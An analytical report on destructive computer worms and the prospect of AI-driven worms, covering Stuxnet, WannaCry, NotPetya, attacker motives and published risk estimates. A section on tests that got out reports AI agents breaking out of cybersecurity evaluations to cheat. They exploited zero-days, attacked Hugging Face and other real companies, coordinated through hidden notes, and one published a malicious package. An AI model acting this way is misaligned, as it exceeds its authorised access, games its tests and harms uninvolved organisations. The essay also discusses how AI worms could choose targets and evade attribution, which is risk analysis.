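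Those later versions spread too far. An antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. By the end of September it had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Halstead and Righetti leave Stuxnet out of their list of major worms because they do not think it caused the $800 million in damage that Johansmeyer's list requires. Johansmeyer's data puts the damage at $2.9 billion, but they could not find a source for that figure. The makers lost their secrecy and several exploits they could have kept using for espionage, but no country publicly punished them.

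### WannaCry

North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money. The worm used the leaked EternalBlue exploit and had no known limit on where it could spread. The attack began on 12 May 2017, and its victims included many British hospitals.

An accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. A likely explanation for this check is that the makers wanted to hide the worm from researchers, whose test systems often answer every request a program makes. After Marcus Hutchins registered the address, new copies got an answer and shut down.

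WannaCry earned only about $250,000, but Halstead and Righetti estimate that it caused about $1 billion in damage, roughly 4,000 times as much. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya, with modest changes to the code, could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over WannaCry and other attacks, but he was out of reach of American courts. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, so other governments had few ways left to punish it.

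### NotPetya

NotPetya was meant to damage Ukraine. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) reconstructs the operation from interviews in Ukraine, forensic reports and leaked Russian documents. Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. In May 2017 it used the company's update server to distribute a smaller program, XData, which infected 134 victims. On 22 June it sent out NotPetya the same way, and five days later it activated the worm on every infected machine. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed to recover the files.

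NotPetya entered through Ukrainian accounting software, which concentrated the attack on Ukraine, where about 75 percent of the infections occurred. But it also used EternalBlue and stolen administrator rights to spread through any network that an infected machine belonged to, so a foreign company with one Ukrainian office could lose computers around the world. The worm reached organisations in 65 countries, and forensic investigators concluded that Sandworm had underestimated how well it would spread.

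The victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and Rosneft, Russia's biggest oil producer, according to EuRepoC (2023), a database of cyber incidents. The usual estimate of the total damage, which Halstead and Righetti also give, is about $10 billion. Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, could trace about $4.9 billion of it to particular victims, and no more than $560 million to Ukraine. If these figures are roughly right, more than nine-tenths of the damage fell on countries Russia was not trying to attack.

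Ukraine's loss came to about 0.5 percent of its economic output that year, but the country did not change its pro-European policy. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia publicly blamed Russia. The United States imposed sanctions in 2018, including on the leaders of Russian military intelligence, and charged six of the agency's officers in 2020.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that such problems are normal for cyber operations because of what he calls the subversive trilemma. Attackers want three things that are hard to have together:

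- **Speed** is how soon an operation has its effect, counted from the start of preparation.
- **Intensity** is how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it harms.
- **Control** is how far the attackers can determine what happens to the target systems and what effects follow.

Hackers work secretly in systems that other people designed. They need time to learn how those systems work, so hurrying leads to mistakes and weakens control. Attacking more machines makes it more likely that a victim will notice. Careful attackers therefore take longer and usually have to accept fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an operation can maximise at most two of speed, control and intensity, which includes the scale of the attack.

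BadRabbit is his clearest comparison with NotPetya. Sandworm released it in October 2017, reusing much of NotPetya's code, but made the encryption reversible and relied on victims to install a fake Adobe Flash Player update.

| Operation | Preparation | Reach | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Over three years | More than 100,000 computers | Sabotaged specific equipment, but spread far beyond it |
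| WannaCry | One month from the leak to release | About 230,000 computers | Stopped by an accidental switch |
| NotPetya | Six months | About 670,000 computers | Permanent damage in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit | Twelve months | About 200 targets | Reversible damage, mostly in Russia |

The table fits the theory, but the comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit is weaker than it looks because Sandworm was working on both at once, so we can't tell how much of BadRabbit's extra time went into control. Maschmeyer also tested the theory only on five Russian operations against Ukraine, and Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's low opinion of how useful cyber operations are ignores several key factors. Slowness can also come from an organisation's habits. An article in War on the Rocks says US Cyber Command puts control and intensity ahead of speed because it inherited a patient way of working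 from the NSA, not because the technology requires it.

Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trilemma applies in every setting because all such operations depend on secretly exploiting a system. They therefore become less attractive as a state's goals become more urgent. The trade-off between intensity and control is clear for conventional worms, at least. A worm reaches many machines because nobody has to decide whether to attack each one, which also makes it likely to reach the wrong ones.

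### Has Russia stopped using worms?

Halstead and Righetti write that Russia has not deployed worms since NotPetya. Their source, Bateman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote only that nobody had detected similar "wormable" malware since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

The security company ESET (2022) found HermeticWizard, a worm used in Ukraine a few hours before the invasion. It spread a wiper, a program that destroys data, inside an organisation the attackers had already entered. It tried to connect only to local network addresses. Its operators could tell the first copy to scan every address in its part of the network, but the copies it made on other machines did not repeat the full scan. It could guess passwords, but it had only three to try, and ESET thought they were unlikely to work even on badly protected networks. The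 worm probably relied on access the attackers already had.

ESET could not link HermeticWizard to any known group, but the timing and targets make Russia the obvious suspect. If Russia was responsible, the broader claim is wrong, although HermeticWizard was far smaller in scale than NotPetya. The wiper it carried appeared on hundreds of computers in at least five Ukrainian organisations, and the worm was only one of several ways attackers installed it.

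Other wipers used in Ukraine followed the same pattern, typically making only one hop before they stopped copying themselves, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Russia-Ukraine war, and the fears of NotPetya-style attacks*. Ransomware gangs had already made a similar choice when they used self-spreading code inside a single victim's network. Since 2017, states seem to have given up worms that spread freely between organisations.

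### Why has no state repeated NotPetya?

The gap since 2017 may be partly because such worms were always rare. WannaCry and NotPetya both followed the same leak, so they can count as one event in the 26 years that Johansmeyer's original list covers. If the chance of such an event is one in 26 each year, nine years will pass without one about 70 percent of the time. States may have changed their behaviour since 2017, but the gap alone is weak evidence that they did.

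North Korea has the clearest reason not to release another worm, because targeted theft pays far better. Its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and up to $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. The Bybit theft brought in about 6,000 times as much as WannaCry, and even if North Korea can spend only 1 percent of it, that is still 60 times as much. A worm could also hit China, on which North Korea depends for most of its trade. Halstead and Righetti add that North Korea may lack the ability to build another worm on WannaCry's scale.

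Blowback is a weaker explanation for Russia. Johansmeyer estimates that NotPetya cost Russian companies about $245 million. He assumed that Rosneft and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, lost a fifth as much of their revenue as Maersk and Merck did, because the two Russian companies kept operating, and scaled up the result to cover about 20 victims. He admits that the one-fifth is arbitrary. But even three times his estimate would be less than 0.05 percent of Russia's economy, so he doubts that the damage changed Russian policy.

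His estimate also implies that Russia lost nearly half as much money as Ukraine, the intended victim, though Ukraine lost about 30 times more as a share of its economy. BadRabbit is further evidence that such losses did not deter Russia. Sandworm released it only four months after NotPetya, and 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia.

Foreign retaliation may matter more. In *What the Russian Invasion Reveals About the Future of Cyber Warfare*, Bateman, Beecroft and Wilde (2022) disagree about whether Russia held back. Beecroft thinks the Kremlin may not trust its hackers to keep an attack under control when a mistake could draw in NATO. On the day of the invasion, a Russian attack on the satellite company Viasat also disrupted communications elsewhere in Europe. Bateman doubts that Russia held back, because it was destroying Ukraine's infrastructure by other means and had no reason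 to spare Ukrainian computers. He thinks Russia ran short of capacity and could keep up intense cyberattacks for only a few weeks.

Both could be right, since Russia may have been willing to do anything to Ukrainian computers but wary of hitting Polish or German ones. In that case, a worm that spread freely would have been a bad choice even if Russia had few hackers available. Governments also differ in how much they care about collateral damage and blowback. *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* (Levite, 2023) describes profound differences between Russia and the United States.

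Sanctions probably deter less than the risk of war with NATO. Western governments imposed such heavy sanctions on Russia after the invasion that a few more for a worm would have added little.

States also have a better use for their best exploits in spying, which other governments tolerate more than destruction. Russia hardly faced this choice in 2017, since the exploit EternalBlue was already public.

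Finally, a country at war has other weapons. In the first four months of its invasion of Ukraine, Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and only about 50 destructive cyberattacks, according to figures Bateman cites. He thinks the average missile strike was also more useful than the average cyberattack. A worm may appeal more to a government that wants to hurt a rival without open war, as Russia did in 2017, than to one that is already bombing its rival.

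### Could an AI worm recognise its targets?

The best argument for a state to use an AI worm is that it might spread widely while leaving the state some control over its targets. An agent could read documents, email addresses and network names, and conclude that it had reached a Danish shipping company instead of a Ukrainian ministry. Stuxnet could only check for the equipment its makers had programmed it to recognise, which required detailed knowledge of Natanz, whereas an AI agent could assess organisations its makers had never studied.

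About 167,000 of the 670,000 machines that NotPetya infected were outside Ukraine. If an agent had recognised 99 percent of those machines as foreign and left them alone, it would have damaged about 1,700 outside Ukraine. That would still have caused a diplomatic dispute, but probably not billions of dollars in losses.

Real errors would be less evenly spread, because all copies would use the same model and a mistake about one computer in a company would probably recur on the company's other computers. Some cases have no clear answer, such as a multinational's office in Kyiv whose computers share a network with its headquarters. Defenders could also leave false clues. A Ukrainian company might fill its computers with Russian documents, or plant text telling the agent that it had reached a friendly network.

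Being able to recognise its target would not keep an AI worm secret either. Stuxnet did little harm to the computers it was not aimed at, but investigators still discovered it because it had spread to so many of them. To keep an AI worm secret, a state would have to stop it from copying itself to machines that might not be targets, and it would then reach fewer real targets.

A state could also release an AI worm without giving up its best exploits. The Toronto prototype got in through known flaws and weak passwords, and a government's worm could do the same. Releasing it would still expose the worm's harness, as it would for a criminal, but a state may mind that less than losing a zero-day its spies are still using.

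Maschmeyer expects AI to help attackers control large operations, for instance by mapping networks, but he also expects it to help defenders detect those operations. He therefore thinks the trilemma will probably remain. His 2021 article was written before anyone had built a worm that plans its own attacks, and it does not consider an agent that chooses its own targets.

### Control and denial

A government would find an AI worm harder to predict than a conventional one. Sandworm misjudged how far NotPetya would spread, even though it had distributed XData through the same software company a month earlier. But NotPetya followed fixed instructions, which its makers could have studied more carefully. An AI agent may act differently on two identical machines, so a successful test says less about what it will do after release. A worm that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did,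 might also remove a rule about which countries to avoid.

It is less clear whether an AI worm would make it easier for a state to deny responsibility. Investigators often identify attackers by comparing new malware with older samples, and ESET failed to attribute HermeticWizard partly because it shared no significant code with anything in the company's collection. An AI worm that ran a public model and wrote fresh commands on each machine would leave investigators less to compare. But it might carry a prompt that names, in ordinary language, the country to attack and the companies to spare, whereas investigators have to work out a conventional worm's purpose from its code. The copies might also keep notes on what they had done and why.

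A government could claim that the agent had exceeded its orders. This excuse would probably not help much, since the United States punished Russia for NotPetya even though much of the damage seems to have been accidental. Denial also matters less in wartime. Bateman notes that observers generally assumed Russia was behind every significant cyberattack on Ukraine after the invasion.

### War, sanctions and closed networks

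A destructive AI worm would be most useful for a sudden wave of attacks at the start of a war. But the Toronto worm took days to spread across 33 machines. If a state released a worm that slow early enough to be ready for an invasion, it might alert the victim to the coming invasion. The attackers who used HermeticWizard avoided this problem by breaking into their targets well in advance and spreading the wiper only at the end. AI agents directed from a server could do the same preparation in many more organisations, which would ease the shortage of hackers that Bateman describes. The agents would not need to copy themselves, and the government could still call off the attack.

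A heavily sanctioned state has less to lose if its worm spreads out of control. North Korea also has few computers exposed to the internet, so the worm would do little direct damage there. But its hackers already earn far more by choosing rich targets than by releasing worms, and AI agents could help them attack more of those targets. An AI worm would suit North Korea better for causing damage than for making money, and so far its large operations have mostly aimed to make money.

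States have the strongest reason to let an agent copy itself when the target network is closed, because no command server can reach an agent there. Stuxnet's makers had to plan every step before release, but an agent could find its own way through an unfamiliar network and correct mistakes as it went. When Sandworm attacked Kyiv's power grid in 2016, the group did not realise that the equipment reversed network addresses, so some of its commands never reached their targets. An agent that could read the equipment's responses might have noticed and tried reversing the addresses.

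Few factories or military sites currently have the graphics chips to run the largest model in Palisade's test, though it would fit on a USB stick. The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested could not complete the whole chain. Slow planning would matter less at these sites than on the internet, since Stuxnet, for example, had months to work before anyone found it.

Sabotage would be riskier than moving through the network. Stuxnet's makers knew their target's machinery in detail, while an agent might have to learn by experimenting on a working plant. A wrong guess could set off an alarm or cause an accident the government that released it did not want. Spying is a more likely first use, since an agent that only copies documents can make many mistakes without breaking anything. It would still need a way to get the documents out, perhaps on the same USB sticks that carried it in.

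## Who might release one without expecting a profit?

An AI worm is a poor investment for most gangs and a clumsy weapon for most governments. Those drawbacks matter little to someone who wants attention or revenge, or who thinks AI agents should spread, and they don't apply to someone who builds a worm as a test and lets it out by mistake.

### Hobbyists

Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine large worms that hobbyists and lone professionals released with destructive aims from 1998 to 2005, or about one a year. The range is wide because many of the worms' writers never explained their motives. Morris and Jaschan seem to have wanted mainly to prove a point.

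Most of the difficulties that would deter a gang don't apply to a hobbyist who doesn't expect a profit, because the hobbyist needs no negotiators, no channel for stolen keys and no way to recall the copies. Some hobbyists could also afford the computing time a worm needs before it can run on captured chips.

Winning admiration is harder, because the maker has to tell somebody who may then report them, as Jaschan's acquaintances did in the hope of a reward. Curious people have safer outlets than they had in 2000. They can watch a worm spread through a network of virtual machines and publish the result under their own names, as the Toronto team did. That keeps some of them within the law, but it also means that more people have a working worm they could lose control of.

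### Political hackers

Political hackers have released worms against chosen enemies, as the Indian Snakes did with Yaha. Halstead and Righetti found no case of an organised hacking group intending or foreseeing widespread destruction, and they attributed this partly to fear of prosecution. Governments also impose sanctions on hacking groups as well as other states.

An AI worm would let a handful of activists reach thousands of organisations in a hostile country. But activists usually want a particular enemy to suffer and the public to know why, and a worm that shut down hospitals at home would undermine that message. They can instead rent part of a botnet for a few hundred dollars, or use a server to direct AI agents at a list of targets.

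A worm makes more sense for someone whose grievance is against companies or computers in general. Someone who wants to prove that AI is dangerous could also be tempted to release one, as Morris released his to show how poor security was. That person might leave out any harmful payload, but the worm could still do harm, as Morris's did without one.

### Terrorist groups

No terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm. Several large worms remain unattributed, but Halstead and Righetti think a terrorist group would probably have claimed the credit. They are unsure whether any such group had the skill, so they are cautious about concluding that these groups weren't interested. The absence of such attacks is probably still some evidence of that, because before 2005 a single student could write a worm that reached millions of machines, and a well-funded organisation could have recruited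 someone with that skill.

A group using AI agents would need fewer skilled recruits. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, suggests that terrorists and states could tell agents to attack an enemy, let them cover their own costs through crime, and deny involvement. Deniability matters more to a state than to a group that wants to claim its attacks. The essay assumes that agents can reliably earn more than they cost to run, which its author thought was slightly beyond the best public models at the time.

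Terrorist groups would probably have little interest in releasing a worm, because wiped computers are less frightening than a bombing and the worm could hit their own supporters. But this is a guess about a small number of organisations, any one of which could decide differently. The threat of prison would do little to deter people who already expect to die or go to prison for their cause.

### People who want agents to spread

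Some enthusiasts value self-copying agents for their own sake. Their experiments mostly use programs like OpenClaw, whose agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files plus free software. To reproduce, such an agent only has to rent a server, install the software, copy its files and start the new agent. Current models can do this if the owner gives them a cloud provider login. The copy still depends on a language model running elsewhere.

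Early in 2026, a project called Moltbunker advertised a network on which agents could copy themselves without any company's permission, but it may have been a cryptocurrency scam. The developer of another project, Automaton, wants to release self-copying agents. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly argued against this. Enthusiasts have also let agents try to earn money through betting markets, small paid jobs and new cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts failed, and a few made some money.

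There is no good evidence that any of these agents has started a self-sustaining population. They also don't break into computers, so they are not AI worms. Model vendors, hosting companies and payment services can each cut them off.

Lack of money could lead some of these hobbyists to release a worm. One reader of the essay objected that an independent agent could not compete with large companies, which run the same kind of model more cheaply. If that is right, hobbyists' agents will keep running out of funds, and some hobbyists may be tempted to let their agents steal computing power. Most would presumably be unwilling to break the law. Those who were willing would have an unusual reason to build a worm that carries its own model, because they would want copies that nobody can switch off.

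Someone might also release a self-propagating agent to protect other people's computers. Import AI has suggested that people may need to release protective agents onto the internet, and the idea could appeal to someone who has watched a hostile worm spread. But an agent has to break into a stranger's computer to repair it without permission, and it may damage the machine or resist removal.

### Tests that got out

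Researchers who build worms to study them could release one by accident. The best evidence on how such accidents happen comes from tests in which AI models broke into real companies in 2026.

OpenAI's models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, or flag. The company had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside the company that had internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents found a zero-day, a previously unknown vulnerability, in Artifactory and used it to get online.

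The agents went online to cheat, guessing that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might store the answers. They collected login details that users had left exposed, exploited two more previously unknown flaws and ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

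OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which were not supposed to communicate, left notes for one another on the package server, sharing exploits and dividing up the work. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company but carried on after another posted "GO". Others read the notes, judged the attack unethical and left.

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each, the agent was playing capture the flag, an exercise where it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in an offline simulation and had set no limits on where they could look.

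| Model | What it broke into | What it did as signs of a real target appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Went on to attack after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's systems | Insisted that it was in a simulation and carried on |
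| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The Mythos 5 case came closest to a worm. The model found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and used a free provider after trying to find money for a phone number. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed and ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used login details stolen from it to get further into that company. If the package had also published copies of itself through its victims' accounts, as Shai-Hulud does, the test would have released a worm.

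### Did anything copy itself?

None of these agents is known to have copied itself. Anthropic says none of its models tried to move itself elsewhere, and OpenAI describes no agent installing a model on an outside machine. The models ran on the developers' own servers throughout, so the companies could end the attacks by stopping the tests. Agents did pass goals to one another through notes on OpenAI's package server, somewhat like a prompt worm, but the goals could spread only to agents that OpenAI had already started.

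The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would choose to replicate. Nobody had asked these agents to spread, and they were trying to get a test answer. An accidental worm would also need a model that can run on its victims' hardware and the tools to install it there. Researchers who repeat the Toronto experiment will have both, and they will instruct the agent to copy itself.

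The incidents are better evidence about containment. Two of the richest AI companies wrongly believed they had sealed off their tests. OpenAI relied on software with an undiscovered flaw, and Anthropic relied on an unchecked assumption about its testing partner. University groups and hobbyists have fewer people to check their containment.

Both companies were also slow to understand what had happened. An OpenAI agent first got online on 26 May, and a team there noticed some of this activity within days, but security staff did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July. Anthropic found its first three cases on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April. The fourth had gone unnoticed since January. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. Both companies took longer than a worm spreading at the Toronto pace would need to reach 100,000 machines.

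A worm's maker also can't rely on the agent to stop when it finds itself outside its test environment. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty set-up, but later concluded that its models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make the internet look more real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. The research model that stopped may have done so by luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

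In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic doubts how far those rates carry over to real systems, because the models' outputs described the test as a simulation, this time correctly.

Ordinary users are much less likely to see such behaviour. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal program and instructions. Someone testing a worm built on an open-weight model wouldn't have those protections unless they added them.

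These cases are probably not the only ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, believes that other companies have kept similar break-ins quiet, Common Dreams reported.

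In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Break-ins happened despite this low rate because the company runs so many tests. The number of accidental worm releases would likewise depend on how many people test worms, rather than on how many want to do harm.

### One in 100,000

A motive that almost everyone finds absurd is enough for a deliberate release if enough people have the means. If a million people were able to release an AI worm and one in 100,000 of them wanted to, ten would try, though nobody has measured the real share who would want to.

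The result depends heavily on how many people are able to do it. The table is based on a fixed share of willing people, one in 100,000, and on the assumption that they decide independently. The last column adds a guess that one in five willing people finishes a working worm and that one in five of those releases it.

| People able to release a worm | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least one does it |
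|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 4% |
| 1 million | 10 | Almost 100% | 33% |

The first row may be too generous for now, because the Toronto team has withheld its harness and few people have shown that they can build one. If someone published a working harness, a row several places further down the table could apply within a week. Something similar happened on a small scale when the source code of Mirai and Shai-Hulud became public and imitators used it.

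The guess about follow-through may be too low. Individuals released about one large destructive worm a year around 2000. If between 100,000 and a million people had the skill then, between one in 100,000 and one in a million of them acted each year. Even the lower rate is higher than the one in 2.5 million used for the last column. But the people who released those worms faced weaker defences and, in de Guzman's case, no law against what he did.

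People also react to the same events. One arrest could frighten off many of them, while one famous release could attract imitators. This makes both years without a release and several releases close together more likely than if each person decided independently.

### Why willing people often do nothing

Lack of skill is probably the strongest restraint on individuals at the moment, but AI is making it less of a barrier. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal with only basic coding skills had been selling ransomware made with AI. An AI worm is much harder to build than that ransomware.

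Refusals by hosted models matter mainly while someone is building the worm, because the finished worm needs no vendor, as Guan and colleagues point out. A hobbyist who needs help writing the harness would do best to ask the strongest models, but their developers can refuse or close the account. Someone who is turned away can try a weaker open-weight model, but the project will take longer and be more frustrating.

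Building a harness could take one person months, which is itself a restraint because anger and curiosity often fade within days. A hobbyist working alone has to stay interested without the pay that keeps a gang member going. Someone who only wants to hurt a former employer can do so much sooner with stolen passwords or a rented botnet.

Criminal law deters people who have something to lose and expect to be caught. Many known worm authors were young, and young people often have little to lose and don't expect to be caught. Courts also treated several of the early young authors leniently. Skilled adults are easier to deter, because the experience that would let them build an AI worm also gets them well-paid jobs that they would lose if convicted. The law does least to prevent accidents, because nobody plans them.

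No large amateur worm followed the EternalBlue leak, which suggests that these restraints can be strong together, though some people may have tried and failed, or released something too small to count. If an AI worm's harness were public, amateurs would have less work left to do than they did after that leak, because the agent could correct many of its own mistakes after release.

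## How likely is a release, and how sound are the published estimates?

The main published estimate comes from Halstead and Righetti, who calculated the yearly chance that somebody releases a worm that destroys data on a large scale. Their own figures work out at about 4 percent a year if AI gets no better, and those they collected from forecasters and cybersecurity experts at 26 and 38 percent. The study covers only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release, so these are not forecasts for AI worms. However, the same two quantities, capability and willingness, determine the risk from both.

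### The formula, worked once

Capability times willingness gives p, the chance that a class attacks within a year. The chance that it doesn't attack is 1 − p. Multiplying those numbers for all five classes gives the chance that nobody attacks, so:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding up the five values of p would count a year in which two classes attack twice.

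To be capable, an attacker has to develop an elite exploit and then build the rest of the worm. The table uses Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates for a year of effort.

| Class | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest | Capability | Willingness | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Lone professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of ten | 6% | 33% | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
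| State teams of 100 | 33% | 100% | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

Multiplying the median estimates gives a 4.2 percent chance of an attack each year, or about one every 24 years. States account for almost all of that chance. Some hobbyist is nearly certain (99 percent) to be willing to attack, but hobbyists add nothing to the total because their estimated chance of being able to is zero. Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the whole range of each estimate, so this calculation only approximates theirs.

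Halstead and Righetti base the near-zero figures for individuals mainly on cost. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and Halstead and Righetti think an elite exploit costs between $100,000 and $1 million to develop, while their classification gives a lone professional a budget of $10,000. They also used an AI model to sort through 287 zero-days that attackers had used, and found nine since 2020 that probably count as elite exploits. They traced none of the nine to a hobbyist or lone professional.

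The figures for building the rest of the worm are less reliable. A month after the EternalBlue leak, somebody released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the NSA's stolen tools, compared with two in WannaCry. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. Nobody knows how skilled the developer was or whether several people were involved. If one person built it, the figures of 1 and 8 percent may be too low, and at least one individual who could have destroyed data chose not to.

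### Seventeen people and four experts

Halstead and Righetti collected outside opinions with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. Some were cybersecurity experts, and the others were "superforecasters", who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

In July and August 2025, 13 forecasters and 8 experts answered the survey, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, after Anthropic had disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign that used its model, all 13 forecasters answered again, but only 4 experts did. The willingness and capability figures come from this second wave. With four experts, the median is the midpoint between the two middle answers, so one changed answer could move it a long way.

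Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study. Participants read a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' own numbers, which kept participants from copying them. They could not discuss their answers with one another. Most of the questions concerned hypothetical situations, so nobody will ever score the answers to those.

| At least one member willing within a year | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Forecasters |
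|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State teams of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

These percentages are for whole classes, not individual members. If a million hobbyists decide independently, 99 percent means that about five of them are willing on average. For the five strongest states, 35 percent means that each has about one chance in twelve of being willing in a given year. Halstead and Righetti later wrote that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

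The published 99 percent estimate for hobbyists rests more on how many hobbyists there are than on history. If individuals released destructive worms at random times, at the historical rate of about one a year, the chance of at least one release in a given year would be about 63 percent. However, most hobbyists could not have written a worm even in that period, so the record misses people who were willing to release one but lacked the skill.

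### Would a criminal team do it?

The estimates differ most for teams of ten, which include ransomware gangs. If there are 100 such teams, an estimate of 4 percent implies that about one team in 2,450 is willing in a given year, while an estimate of 90 percent implies about one in 44.

Halstead and Righetti rely partly on the lack of widely destructive worms from criminal groups between 1998 and 2008, when some groups could very likely have built one. There are 10 to 100 times fewer teams than individuals, so they also estimate that the yearly chance would be between 2 and 17 percent if both had the same motives. They settle on 2 to 5 percent because gangs have more to lose.

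The record before 2009 is weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals had no convenient way to collect thousands of anonymous ransoms before bitcoin. The EternalBlue leak is a better test, since by 2017 gangs had the exploit, working ransomware and bitcoin. But Halstead and Righetti give teams only a 33 percent chance of being able to build the rest of the worm. Even if there was a 90 percent chance that some gang was willing, a year without a criminal worm would be about 70 percent likely, so the absence of one after the leak doesn't rule out the forecasters' figure.

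Some of the gap may come from different readings of the question. Halstead and Righetti were thinking of a worm that could damage a whole country, while a respondent might have counted a smaller ransomware worm. Their low figure is a better fit for an uncontrolled worm, given how much a successful gang has to lose. The choice of figure hardly matters while teams lack exploits, since replacing 4 percent with 90 percent in their calculation raises the yearly total only from 4 to 6 percent. It would matter far more if AI gave every team an exploit.

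### Nine quiet years

With the experts' medians, the same formula gives a 38 percent yearly chance of a data-destroying worm, mostly from the strongest states. The forecasters' medians give 26 percent, mostly from criminal teams and middle-ranking states. The three groups therefore disagree about who would attack as well as how often.

We can compare these figures with the nine years since NotPetya, which have passed without a large worm. The chance of that would have been about 1 percent if the yearly chance of a large worm were 38 percent, 7 percent if it were 26 percent, and 68 percent if it were 4 percent. Respondents were asked about the year ahead, so their estimates may not apply to earlier years, but the states that account for most of the experts' total were already capable in 2018. The comparison counts less against the estimates if respondents also included small worms, such as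 the one attackers used in Ukraine in 2022.

The historical rate alone falls in between. Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, which gives about 13 percent a year. Counting them as one event gives about 6 percent. This supports a baseline in the single digits, and the experts' figure looks too high.

The groups agree more closely on capability than on willingness, but their capability estimates are not fully independent. Halstead and Righetti moved theirs towards the survey answers where their own evidence was ambiguous.

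### If AI could write elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti then asked what would change if a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of lone professionals to develop elite exploits within three months. They told respondents to assume that the AI model was open-weight and had no safeguards.

The experts' median chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose to 41 percent, 3.5 times their baseline. The forecasters' median rose to 15 percent, three times their baseline. Expected damage from all data-destroying worms that year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the forecasters. Halstead and Righetti consider even those baselines implausibly high, because they are about ten times what the historical record implies. The proportional increase is probably more informative than the dollar amounts.

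Under Halstead and Righetti's formula, the estimate depends heavily on whether AI also helps with the rest of the worm. If a quarter of lone professionals can develop the exploit but their chance of building the rest stays at 8 percent, p for the class is 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 percent, and the total for all attackers rises only from 4 to 6 percent. If AI does the rest of the work too, p is 21 percent and the total is about 25 percent. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that writes elite exploits would probably be good at the rest as well, because both depend on general programming ability.

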